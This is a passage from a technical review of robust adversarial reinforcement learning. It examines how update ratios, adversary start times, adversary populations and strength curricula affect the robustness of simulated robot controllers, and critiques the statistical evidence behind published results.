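Most of the convergence results favour an adversary that learns faster than the protagonist. Researchers have tried both this arrangement and its reverse in experiments with neural networks. They have also delayed the adversary's start and split one training budget among several adversaries.

### Extra updates for the protagonist

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues tested the widest range of update ratios among these experiments, giving the extra updates to the protagonist. They used a modified form of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which learns from random batches of stored experience. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action, and adjusts the policy's weights to raise this estimate. In the adversarial form, both players share one store of experience and one critic, and the adversary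 adjusts its weights to lower the estimate. The protagonist takes N gradient steps, then the adversary takes one. Tessler and colleagues fixed N in advance because convergence is hard to measure during training.

The order comes from the exact algorithm underlying the method. That algorithm finds the protagonist's best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary part of the way towards its own reply. In the takeover version of the game, where the adversary replaces the protagonist's action with probability α, the algorithm provably converges, and it still does if the players swap roles. The theory therefore left open which player should get the extra training.

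The tuning experiments used one task, Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. Tessler and colleagues tried N = 2, 5, 10 and 20, which correspond to update ratios of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They also tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and three ways of exploring. Each configuration had five seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers) and 100 test episodes at the end of training. The tests had no adversary but changed the robot's mass to values not used in training, so they measured robustness to a wrong model, which can differ from worst-case return.

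In the takeover version, performance depended clearly on α and peaked between 0.1 and 0.15. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 with ten protagonist updates per adversary update. In the blended version, where the simulator executes a mixture of the two actions on the same robot, they found no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change performance radically. They chose α = 0.1 with one protagonist update per adversary update, a ratio that was not among the four listed for the sweep. Their written conclusions describe how performance varies with α but give only the chosen values for the ratio.

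The sweep changed the protagonist's number of updates as well as the ratio. In the paper's pseudocode, a block of updates follows every environment step, so the protagonist makes ten times as many updates at N = 20 as at N = 2 from the same amount of experience. An advantage for a large N could come from the weaker adversary or from the protagonist's extra updates.

The perturbation limit α also changes the relative size of the two agents' updates, because it scales the protagonist's gradient by 1 − α and the adversary's by α. With plain gradient steps, equal learning rates and gradients of otherwise equal size, α = 0.1 makes each adversary step one ninth as long as a protagonist step. At N = 10, the protagonist then moves about 90 times as far as the adversary in each round. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove most of the effect of α on step size. Without such rescaling,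 raising α makes the adversary both stronger and quicker to learn.

Tessler and colleagues also ran the reverse schedule, with several adversary updates per protagonist update. Their theory predicted no change in the takeover version and worse results in the blended one. In practice, the stronger adversary made performance worse. They suggest this may have happened because the protagonist received fewer updates, as training lasted for the same number of steps under both schedules, or because a better-trained adversary drove the pair more quickly to a poor solution. The first reason could be enough on its own, since changing the update ratio from ten-to-one to one-to-ten leaves the protagonist with a tenth of its updates. A run that kept the protagonist's full number of updates and added the extra adversary updates would have distinguished the two explanations.

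Another of their experiments shows that the adversary affects training through more than its updates. The researchers let the protagonist act alone during data collection but kept the adversarial objective when updating the networks. In the blended version, most of the benefit remained and so came from the objective. In the takeover version, the benefit appeared only if the adversary also acted during data collection. Its interference also replaced ordinary exploration in that version, where protagonists trained without added exploration noise still outperformed the non-robust baseline. Changing the update ratio alters how well the adversary chooses its actions but not how often it interferes, so the ratio may matter less where much of the benefit comes from the interference itself.

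The settings chosen on Hopper also worked on most of the other simulated tasks without further tuning, but on the inverted pendulum the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit every task, and that on the pendulum an adversary with a large α can make balancing impossible. They did not vary the ratio there, so the ratio chosen on Hopper could also have caused the failure.

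### Extra updates for the adversary

Three years later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* tested the opposite schedule, with three adversary updates per protagonist update. It cites the 2019 work of Tessler and colleagues for this schedule, but their main method updates the protagonist more often than the adversary. The schedule instead matches their reversed experiment, in which extra adversary updates lowered performance.

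The paper compares ways of updating the players in the ordinary zero-sum game and in its own game, RRL-Stack, which also rewards the adversary if the oracle, the separately trained third agent, can solve the environment. One-to-one alternation and the three-to-one schedule appear in both games. The Stackelberg gradient, which corrects the protagonist's update for the adversary's expected response, appears only in RRL-Stack. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an earlier method in which a learner accounts for how its own update affects its opponent's learning, appears only in the zero-sum game. Comparing LOLA with the Stackelberg gradient therefore changes both the game and the update rule, although the Stackelberg update resembles LOLA for intermediate values of the constant λ.

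All agents used the Adam optimiser with the same learning rate. Each result comes from five seeds, with 48 test episodes for each trained policy.

In the first task, a car has to merge onto a highway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. In the zero-sum game with three adversary updates, the adversary soon learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value after about 20 iterations and stayed there for the rest of training. It learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With the Stackelberg gradient in RRL-Stack, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move to the far lane, out of the other car's way. Protagonists trained this way also earned much higher and less variable rewards when the researchers fixed the other car's aggressiveness at values from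 0 to 10.

This result is weak evidence against a ratio of three, because the successful method differed from the failed one in its objective and update rule as well as its ratio. An adversary that can make the task impossible may also learn to do so at any ratio. In that case, fewer adversary updates would only delay the failure, and preventing it would require a tighter perturbation limit or a different objective.

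The second task, LunarLander, offers a closer comparison because the researchers kept the RRL-Stack game and its objective fixed. The protagonist fires a spacecraft's engines to land it, and the adversary delays each command by up to ten steps. The researchers compared one-to-one updates, three adversary updates per protagonist update, and the Stackelberg gradient. The Stackelberg gradient gave more stable training and much less variation in performance than the other two. The paper's conclusion does not rank one-to-one against three-to-one updates. The experiment therefore supports using the Stackelberg gradient to update the protagonist, at least on this task, but does not settle how many updates the adversary should have.

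In the same task, the objective mattered even when the update rule stayed the same. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the adversary's objective rewards hurting the protagonist, and the remainder goes to the oracle's success. Protagonists were robust at weights of 0.4 and 0.5, overly conservative at 0.6 and 1.0, and not robust at 0. A weight of 1.0 removes the oracle's influence and restores the zero-sum objective, so the Stackelberg gradient alone did not prevent over-conservatism. This makes it more likely that the objective contributed to the failure on the highway too. An automatic rule for setting the weight performed about as well as the best fixed values.

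The training curves for the highway task are plotted against the protagonist's iterations. On that scale, the three-to-one schedule gives the adversary three times as many updates as a one-to-one schedule would, while the protagonist gets the same number. This avoids the main problem in the reversed experiment of Tessler and colleagues, but the scale omits the computation required for the adversary's extra updates and the oracle's training. RRL-Stack could therefore use more simulation than either ordinary schedule and still look equally fast on the graph.

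### Turn-taking and a late start

Another way to limit the adversary's training budget is to delay its introduction. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a car from camera images in the TORCS racing simulator. The protagonist drove alone for the first 550,000 environment steps. Pan and colleagues chose this delay because they had observed that when the adversary was present too early, the protagonist could not obtain any reward, as it needed time to learn basic driving first.

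The researchers timed the adversary's introduction to follow the protagonist's exploration schedule. The protagonist began with entirely random actions, and the share of random actions fell to 2 per cent by step 500,000. The researchers then allowed another 50,000 steps for learning to settle before adding the adversary. If the adversary had been present from the start, it would have disturbed a car that was already steering at random, and the protagonist would have had few good drives to learn from.

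Pan and colleagues observed the early failure but report no measured comparison of start times and no number of seeds. Their observation shows that an early adversary can prevent learning in this task, but not that 550,000 steps is the best delay. Pinto and colleagues introduced the adversary in the first round and still obtained robust walkers, so the problem does not affect every task. The difference may arise because the adversary takes full control of the car in the racing experiments but only adds a limited force in RARL. The 2023 work on bounded rationality curricula gradually increases the adversary's strength instead of using a single starting time.

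After the delay, the players alternated within each episode, with the protagonist taking ten actions and then the adversary taking one. This ten-to-one pattern determines how often the adversary can interfere, so it works as part of the perturbation limit and is not an update ratio. The adversary controls one step in eleven, or about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Tessler and colleagues chose for their takeover version, but its turns come at regular intervals instead of at random.

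The algorithm updated both players' networks every four environment steps, each from its own store of experience, so the update ratio was one. Over 44 steps, the protagonist gathers 40 new actions and the adversary four, but each gets 11 updates. On average, the algorithm therefore reuses each of the adversary's actions about ten times as often as each of the protagonist's. Updating the adversary more often in this set-up would reuse its scarce data even more, which could make it overfit to its few past interventions. In RARL, both players would gather equal amounts of new data at the same update ratio.

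The experiments also include a control in which random perturbations follow the same schedule, so the random adversary interferes as often as a learned one but has no training budget. Pan and colleagues measured crashes by a penalty per episode, where values closer to zero are better. The protagonists below all use the same type of network.

| Perturbations in training | Tested without perturbations | Tested with random perturbations | Tested with a trained adversary |
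|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Learned adversary, both players sensitive to risk | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The protagonist trained against a learned adversary had half the crash penalty of the one trained with random perturbations, under both adversarial and random perturbations. The result under random perturbations is more convincing, because the protagonist trained with them had practised on exactly that test and still did worse. Without any perturbations, however, the protagonist trained with random perturbations had the smaller penalty, −0.10 against −0.30.

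The last row adds a risk term. Each player has ten estimates of every action's value, and the disagreement among them measures risk. The protagonist avoids actions on which the estimates disagree, while the adversary seeks them out. The additional gain required no change to the update ratio or the start time, so how the adversary uses its training can matter as well as how much it gets.

### Separate batches, shared training and resets

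In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which applies RARL's alternating blocks to an adversary that falsifies observations. The length of each player's block can be set separately, but for simplicity they set both to one in every experiment. They therefore tested only a ratio of one with the shortest possible blocks.

Both players used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that also limits how far each update can change the policy. ATLA collects a batch of the same size for each player, so each protagonist update takes twice as many environment steps as in ordinary PPO.

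Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each configuration on four simulated robots, tested the finished policies with a range of attacks, and report the agent with median robustness. This makes a lucky seed less likely to decide the result than the usual practice of training a few agents. One comparison also bears on the adversary's budget, because it includes an earlier defence that trains no separate adversary and instead falsifies observations by following the gradient of a critic. On Hopper, the protagonist trained this way had a return of 291 under the strongest attack, while the ATLA protagonist with the same kind of network had 976. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the returns were 447 and 2,170.

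A trained adversary thus did better than a low-compute heuristic, although the two differ in the kind of attack as well as in training. The standard deviation of the HalfCheetah figure across episodes was 2,097, nearly as large as the mean. Every ATLA protagonist faced an adversary that had received the same number of updates, so the experiments cannot show whether two or three adversary updates per protagonist update would have protected it better, or whether fewer than one would have been enough.

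VALT, a method from 2025, avoids the separate training of the two players that doubles ATLA's training requirements. It also resets the adversary every 1,000 to 2,000 steps. At any fixed update ratio, an adversary without resets accumulates training throughout the run, whereas resets limit its training to one interval. Doubling the interval from 1,000 to 2,000 steps therefore doubles the most training that any one adversary can have, even though the total over the run stays the same.

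Resetting the adversary makes the protagonist train repeatedly against an opponent that has only just begun to learn, which by itself moves training further from the worst case. But each new adversary may find a different weakness, whereas an old one can keep using strategies it learned against an earlier version of the protagonist. Which effect dominates depends on how quickly a new adversary becomes effective compared with the interval between resets.

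### Several adversaries on one budget

A protagonist can defeat a well-trained adversary and still fail against another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot can learn to lean north, which makes it fall when the wind stops or changes direction. Training the same adversary further does not necessarily help, because at any moment the adversary has one fixed policy, which prepares the robot for only one pattern of wind.

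Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP) trains several adversaries from different random starting weights and picks one at random for each episode. In this variant of Tessler and colleagues' blended game, the adversary adds its action to the protagonist's and can contribute at most a quarter of the protagonist's largest action. RAP uses PPO and updates the protagonist and adversaries at the end of each iteration, rather than in separate training blocks. The protagonist learns from all the trajectories, and each adversary learns from those in which it took part. With one adversary, both players therefore learn from every environment step.

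To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs that had used different seeds and ran 20 trials of each combination. Protagonists trained with one adversary earned high rewards against that adversary but very low rewards against those from other runs. The adversaries all obeyed the same limits, so the protagonists should have been able to withstand all of them, and their high rewards at the end of training were a misleading measure of robustness.

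Protagonists trained with three adversaries kept most of their reward when they faced adversaries trained against other protagonists. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the three adversaries might have been weaker because each had less training data. The test also averages the reward over all three, which could hide one damaging adversary. Since none of these adversaries had trained against the protagonist it met, the test cannot show how low the reward would fall against a best-response adversary. To support the claim that the robustness was real, the researchers cite separate tests without an adversary, in which they changed the friction of different parts of the robot and the floor.

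Those tests covered eight combinations of friction values not used in training or tuning. Each run had 700 iterations of 100,000 environment steps, or 70 million steps in total. The table gives the average reward over ten seeds and the average number of steps available to each adversary.

| | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per adversary | – | 70 million | 23 million | 14 million |
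| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, training with three adversaries, each given a third of the data, produced a far better protagonist than training with one adversary given all of it. The gain was smaller on HalfCheetah and almost absent on the four-legged Ant. Hopper's improvement came from five of the eight tests, where reward rose from about 1,200 with one adversary to about 2,200 with three. On the other three tests, every adversarially trained protagonist scored between 490 and 610, about the same as one trained without an adversary. HalfCheetah results also became more variable. In one test, the mean rose from 5,980 with one adversary to 6,440 with three, while the standard deviation rose from 290 to 1,620.

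Vinitsky and colleagues then varied the number of adversaries on Hopper up to eleven, the most their machines could hold in memory. They kept the total number of environment steps fixed and ran ten seeds for every population size. Reward on the friction tests rose with each added adversary up to three and then generally declined. With eleven adversaries, each learned from only about 9,100 steps per iteration, or 6.4 million over the run. The researchers had predicted diminishing returns because they expected adversaries with too little data to be poorly trained and the protagonist to learn to exploit their mistakes.

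The decline fits that prediction, but Vinitsky and colleagues caution that they have not definitively shown that smaller batches cause it. With more adversaries, the protagonist also meets each one less often and has to cope with more kinds of perturbation at once. The researchers also selected some hyperparameters separately for different numbers of adversaries, so the runs may differ in more than population size. One way to test the explanation would be to train eleven adversaries with a batch large enough to give each one 33,000 steps per iteration, as in a population of three. If reward still declined, lack of adversary data could not be the reason. The protagonist would also get more data in such a run, so the experiment would need a control for that.

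The rise from one adversary to three has no settled explanation either. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a population may approximate an equilibrium in which the adversary mixes several strategies, or that more adversaries raise the chance that at least one is strong. They also ask whether a single adversary would do as well if given a random input that let it change strategy between episodes. Testing this would matter for budgets, because such an adversary could learn from all 70 million steps and still be unpredictable. ATLA (2021) and RRL-Stack (2022) went back to a single adversary without such an input.

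### Whether the adversary should get more updates

In their 2024 survey, Schott and colleagues advise giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist. This advice is consistent with the guarantees that require the adversary to stay close to its best response, but the experiments provide little direct support for it. The experiments also show that the amount of data per update can vary widely.

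| Method | Adversary updates per protagonist update | Data for each learner |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, takeover version | 0.1 | One shared store |
| Tessler and colleagues, blended version | 1 | One shared store |
| Pan and colleagues | 1 | Ten protagonist actions for each adversary action |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Equal, separate batches |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, n adversaries | 1 for each adversary | All steps for the protagonist, 1/n for each adversary |

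All these methods improved robustness on at least some tasks without giving any adversary more updates than the protagonist. Giving the adversary more updates is therefore unnecessary as a general rule, although a higher ratio might have improved each method further. The results were discouraging in the two cases where researchers gave the adversary more updates. But the reversed schedule of Tessler and colleagues also reduced the protagonist's updates, and the 2022 highway adversary could make the protagonist's task impossible. Neither failure shows that a better-trained adversary is harmful when the protagonist keeps its own budget and the task remains solvable.

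Two other results support training the adversary well. The learned adversary of Pan and colleagues gave better protection than random interference on the same schedule, and in the population experiments robustness fell as each adversary's data became scarce. Because both comparisons concern adversaries with little or no training, they suggest that too small a budget is harmful but don't show whether an adversary that already has a reasonable number of updates benefits from having more than the protagonist. The swap test suggests that extra training has limits, since a single adversary with 70 million steps still left its protagonist exploitable.

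None of these experiments varied the update ratio alone across a wide range of values. Tessler and colleagues changed the protagonist's total optimisation along with the ratio. The LunarLander comparison kept the game fixed but tested only two ratios at a single learning rate. Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each used one ratio throughout. The population experiments kept total steps constant but varied the number of adversaries, which changes both the variety of attacks and how much training each adversary receives.

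A controlled sweep of the update ratio would need two sets of runs. One would hold the protagonist's updates and environment steps fixed while increasing the adversary's, and the other would hold the combined total fixed. Each ratio would need to be tested with several adversary learning rates, and the protagonist's blocks of consecutive updates would have to be equally short in every run.

This would be affordable on a task like Hopper. Suppose the sweep covers one, two, four and eight adversary updates per protagonist update, with three learning rates, ten seeds and a separate batch for every update. If the two sets share their one-to-one runs, the sweep needs 210 runs. The higher ratios take longer when the protagonist's budget is fixed, so these 210 runs would require about as much simulation as 750 runs of the population experiments. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated that repeating their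 150 final runs on rented computers in 2020 would cost about 100 dollars, so the sweep would have cost roughly 500 dollars at the same prices.

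## Experiments that limit or gradually raise the adversary's strength

The result of an update-ratio sweep may hold only at the perturbation limit used. Suppose a walking robot takes 20 environment steps per stride. A push of 1 unit topples it only at one vulnerable step, while a push of 5 units topples it at any step. The adversary pushes once per stride with the maximum force allowed. If the limit is 1, an untrained adversary pushing at random topples the robot in one stride out of 20, while a fully trained adversary topples it in every stride. If the limit is 5, both topple it in every stride, so extra training makes no difference.

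The trained adversary with a limit of 1 and the untrained adversary with a limit of 5 do the same damage. Against the trained adversary, the protagonist can prevent falls by steadying itself at the vulnerable step, and the higher return reinforces that change. Against the untrained adversary, the same change doesn't affect the return, because a push of 5 units topples the robot at every step. The return no longer depends on the protagonist's actions, which may be one cause of the instability that Pinto and colleagues noted with very large forces.

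Raising the limit during training makes new attacks possible, and an adversary that was close to its best response under the old limit may need many more updates to find them. The schedule for raising the limit can therefore change how well trained the adversary is, even if the update ratio stays the same.

### A fixed limit and one that adapts

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) measured how a fixed limit on the adversary's strength affects performance. They used the blended game of Tessler and colleagues, where α is the adversary's share of each action, and compared α = 0.2, α = 0.01 and ordinary training on three simulated robots. The strong adversary (α = 0.2) markedly lowered return in the training environment on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the weak one left it about the same. When the researchers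 changed the robots' mass, protagonists trained against the strong adversary kept a larger share of their return on most tasks. The strong adversary may also have learned faster, because α scales its gradient too.

Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (A2P) adjusts α, the strength of the adversary's attack, during training. The algorithm compares the distance between the protagonist's and adversary's actions with a running average of that distance. In the published formula, α rises when the actions are closer together than average and falls when they are further apart. The paper's explanation describes the opposite adjustment, with a weaker attack when the actions are close. With five seeds per task, A2P protagonists earned higher rewards than those trained with a fixed α or with no adversary in most tests with changed mass and friction. They also did better than protagonists trained with a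 randomly chosen α.

A2P needs a starting value for α, a step size and a weight for the running average. Liu and colleagues tuned the starting value on Hopper and used the result, 0.1, on every task. They also tried six averaging weights on Hopper and concluded that the method is robust to this setting. Across those weights, mean return ranged from 2,678 to 3,043 without an attack and from 1,590 to 2,621 when an attack falsified the observations.

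At a weight of 1, one of the six tested, the running average stays at its initial value of zero, so every distance exceeds it and the formula keeps lowering α until the adversary has no influence. Yet this setting had the second-highest return in both tests. Either the code differs from the published formula, or the adaptive adversary adds little on this task.

### An adversary that becomes more rational

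*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* leaves the force limit alone and controls how reliably the adversary picks its most damaging action. The method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), rewards both players for randomness:

max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν) + βH(μ) − T·H(ν)

H is a policy's entropy, and T is the adversary's temperature (α in the paper's notation). Against a fixed protagonist, the adversary that does best under this objective chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

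exp(−Q(s, a) / T)

where Q(s, a) is the return that the protagonist can still expect after that action. Suppose one push would leave a return of 50 and another would leave 60. The adversary picks the more damaging push about 52 per cent of the time at T = 100, 73 per cent at T = 10 and almost always at T = 1. Game theorists call such a player boundedly rational, and a pair of policies that respond to each other in this way is a quantal response equilibrium. As both players' temperatures approach zero, it becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

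At a high temperature, a well-trained adversary acts much like an untrained one, but it continues to learn. QARL updates the adversary from the first iteration and gives it the temperature as an input. By the time the temperature falls, the adversary has already had many updates, unlike the adversary in Pan and colleagues' racing experiments, which joins late.

Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution over positive numbers.
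2. Freeze the protagonist, run episodes at those temperatures and update the adversary.
3. Freeze the adversary, run new episodes at the same temperatures and update the protagonist.
4. Shift the distribution towards zero as far as two constraints allow. The protagonist's estimated return must not fall below a threshold ξ, and the new distribution may differ from the old one by at most ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

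The threshold ξ pauses the curriculum when the protagonist is failing, and ε limits its speed. In the theory, the temperature starts at infinity, where the adversary acts completely at random, but in the experiments the average temperature starts at 0.05 and moves towards 0.001. At 0.05, the formula already makes one push 2.7 times as likely as another if it lowers the protagonist's return by 0.05 more, so the adversary can favour damaging pushes as soon as its value estimates are accurate. The temperature also has the same units as the return, so if a task's rewards were multiplied by ten, the adversary would need ten times the temperature to behave in the same way.

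The experiments cover 15 control tasks with ten seeds each. In each of 200 iterations, each player gets five episodes of up to 500 environment steps, for a total of about 500,000 steps per player. The training budget is the same with and without a curriculum. Two of the comparison methods raise the force limit instead of lowering the temperature. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) keeps the limit at zero for 40 iterations and then raises it linearly to full strength at iteration 160. Its adversary finds each push by gradient descent and has no policy to train. The other method, the force curriculum, applies QARL's automatic schedule to the force limit. The table gives average changes relative to Soft Actor-Critic without an adversary.

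| Method | What changes during training | Return against a newly trained adversary | Return with changed mass or friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin method of Kamalaruban and colleagues | Noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | Force limit, linearly | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | Force limit, automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Temperature, automatically | +4.2% | +48.7% |

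QARL protagonists did better than ordinary ones on all 15 tasks when mass or friction changed. The average gain was 48.7 per cent, but the median was about 26 per cent. The average overstates the typical gain because it gives large weight to tasks where both methods nearly failed. On Hopper-Stand, where the robot has to stand up, the return rose from 4 to 12, which alone adds about 13 percentage points to the average.

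The largest difference between QARL and RARL came on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and reward is sparse. Against a newly trained adversary, RARL's protagonists had an average return of 47 and QARL's had 203. When rewards are rare, a strong adversary can prevent an inexperienced protagonist from ever receiving one, and starting with a weaker adversary should avoid this problem. But ordinary training, with no adversary, reached 188, so most of QARL's advantage over RARL on this task came from avoiding the harm that RARL's adversary did.

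The force curriculum's poor results are weaker evidence against raising a force limit than they appear. When catching a ball in a cup, protagonists trained with it had a return of 476 against a newly trained adversary but only 63 without one. On an easier pole-swinging task, the returns were 367 and 163. A protagonist should not need an opponent to perform well, so these results may reflect a fault in how the method handles zero force.

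### Successors that change the value estimates

Two later methods, UACER (2025) and RACER (2026), come from one research group and build on QARL's code. Both address a problem with the critics. Soft Actor-Critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their return estimates to avoid overestimation. An adversary makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate may be far too low.

UACER gives each player five critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple falls from 1 to about 0.2 over training. Early on, this favors actions with uncertain values, which encourages exploration. *UACER* also reran RARL and QARL on four tasks with the original settings, but with five seeds instead of ten. The table shows average returns against a newly trained adversary.

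| Task | RARL, 2023 | QARL, 2023 | RARL, rerun | QARL, rerun | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse reward | 47 | 203 | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker-Run | 308 | 336 | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper-Hop | 40 | 46 | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah-Run | 316 | 340 | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

In the rerun, QARL had no clear advantage over RARL on any of the four tasks. Its large lead on the sparse-reward task disappeared, although results there vary so much that a real difference could easily go undetected with five seeds. UACER led on all four tasks, by a wide margin on three. Removing its optimistic way of combining the critics reduced robustness more than any other change. Some of the problems that researchers attribute to an overly strong adversary may therefore come from how the protagonist estimates values.

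To measure training stability, *UACER* tests each protagonist every five iterations under changed mass and friction and averages the percentage drops between successive tests. A lower average means steadier training.

| Method | Cartpole, sparse reward | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 61 ± 54 | 3.4 ± 1.9 | 33 ± 9 | 4.5 ± 4.7 |
| RARL | 56 ± 41 | 3.9 ± 2.1 | 30 ± 12 | 6.9 ± 2.9 |
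| QARL | 36 ± 28 | 4.5 ± 0.8 | 36 ± 6 | 8.7 ± 4.9 |
| UACER | 17 ± 10 | 1.7 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 8 | 7.7 ± 3.5 |

UACER was the steadiest method on three tasks. QARL's average drop was larger than RARL's on three tasks, so lowering the temperature gradually did not make training visibly smoother. Because the drop is measured as a percentage, small falls look large when returns are low. A fall from 4 to 2 counts as 50 per cent, while a fall from 400 to 398 counts as 0.5 per cent, so a method that barely learns can look very unstable. A method whose return stays at the same poor level would look perfectly stable.

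RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses two critics and adds a penalty when they disagree. It also changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + D), where r is the protagonist's reward and D grows when the protagonist is in danger, for example when a walker's torso sinks below a set height. The adversary's force limit stays the same, but it loses reward for keeping the protagonist close to falling, so it has less reason to use its full force on an already unsteady robot. On Walker-Run, this reward gave higher and steadier returns than leaving out the danger term or rewarding attacks in dangerous states.

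Wu and colleagues judge stability by the spread between seeds and by how far the two critics disagree during training. They report less disagreement and higher robustness than with QARL. The penalty directly reduces disagreement, so a lower value shows that the penalty works but is not independent evidence of stable learning. UACER is not among the baselines. Against newly trained adversaries, RACER reached 300 ± 47 on Walker-Run and 310 ± 27 on Cheetah-Run, the two tasks that both papers share, and UACER had the higher mean on each.

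*UACER* labels its spreads as standard errors, but Wu and colleagues report several of the same baseline figures, identical to three decimal places, as standard deviations. It is unclear which label is correct. With five seeds, a standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error, so the averages are much more reliable if the figures are standard deviations.

### What five seeds can establish about a coefficient

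In RACER, the coefficient λ weights a penalty on disagreement between critics and does not control the adversary's strength. Wu and colleagues tested five values of λ with five seeds each. On Hopper-Stand, the average return under changed mass and friction was 93 ± 131 at λ = 0, 88 ± 58 at 0.001 and 122 ± 34 at 0.01 (± standard deviation between seeds).

The second average, 122, is almost a third higher than the first, 93, but an approximate 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from −132 to +190, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no effect or a large loss. The standard errors (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds) are 59 for the first average and 15 for the second. If the true gain were 29 points and the spreads stayed the same, an experiment would need about 170 seeds per setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For the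 increase from λ = 0.001 to λ = 0.01, the interval runs from −38 to +106.

Even these intervals assume that returns are normally distributed. Returns on this task cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 131 around a mean of 93 suggests that they are not. One or two seeds probably learned to stand while the others barely did. If so, the share of seeds that succeed would describe the method better than the average return.

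The spread does not change steadily with λ, so the small spread at λ = 0.01 may not mean that this value makes training more reliable. The spread is 63 at λ = 0.00001 and 144 at λ = 0.0001. Wu and colleagues adopted 0.0001 because it gave the best or nearly the best average on all four tasks. On Hopper-Stand, it has both the highest average, 132, and the largest spread. The results support their observation that no value in this range makes training collapse, but they do not justify ranking the values on this task.

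### Setting the magnitude state by state

A limit on perturbation strength that suits most of a task can be far too high at its hardest point. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong perturbation in open ground, but the same perturbation makes it impossible to cross the bridge. If there is no other route, the agent has nothing left to learn from.

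Their method requires every attack to leave part of the return within reach. Let V_nom be the best return from some state without an attack, and V_worst the best return under the strongest permitted attack. An attack preserves a fraction p of the reward (the paper calls this fraction α) if a policy adapted to the attack can still achieve

V_worst + p(V_nom − V_worst)

With V_nom = 100, V_worst = 20 and p = 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a value of 68. This limit may allow only a tiny perturbation on the bridge but the maximum perturbation in open ground.

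These best returns are unknown in a deep reinforcement learning task, so the algorithm estimates them for a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. It chooses the direction of an attack separately from its magnitude, using a gradient calculation to find the direction in which a false observation would lead to the most damaging action. A critic then estimates the return at 40 candidate magnitudes, and the algorithm selects the largest magnitude whose estimated return meets the target. It draws the actual magnitude at random from a distribution that mostly stays below this value but sometimes exceeds it, so that the critic gets data on the whole range of magnitudes.

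The adversary has no policy to train, but the critic needs its own training budget and has to keep learning throughout the run. Schott and colleagues note that if the critic falls behind as the protagonist changes, the strength of the chosen attacks can drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and the protagonist may then lose robustness it had already learned. Training the critic too little therefore changes the strength of the attack, whereas training the adversary too little in RARL mainly changes how well it directs its attacks.

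The experiments start from a trained HalfCheetah agent and continue its training against false observations, with three seeds per setting. Agents trained at one constant attack magnitude were robust mainly near that magnitude and did worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with magnitudes drawn uniformly at random gave robustness over a wider range. The adaptive method with p = 0.6 had higher returns than either, at every test magnitude and without an attack. Values of p between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well.

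The comparison between constant and random magnitudes is useful in practice because drawing a random magnitude requires no critic and only one number, the maximum. The advantage of the adaptive method is less certain. Schott and colleagues chose p and two magnitude limits by looking at the results. The better runs also occasionally used attacks of up to 0.5 when the nominal maximum was 0.3, so some of the gain could come from these rare strong attacks. The experiments cover only one robot and one kind of attack, so they do not show whether p = 0.6 would suit a task with a real equivalent of the bridge.

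### Which settings remain

QARL still needs a force limit for each task, ranging from 0.0005 on a two-link pendulum to 600 for wind in a maze. It also adds a threshold, ξ, which is set for each task and ranges from 1 to 2,000. It uses the same speed limit, ε = 0.5, for all 15 tasks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* reports robustness to changed mass and friction for five values of ε. The table compares these results with training without an adversary.

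| Speed limit ε | Cartpole, sparse reward | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158 | 207 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 142 | 221 | 17 |
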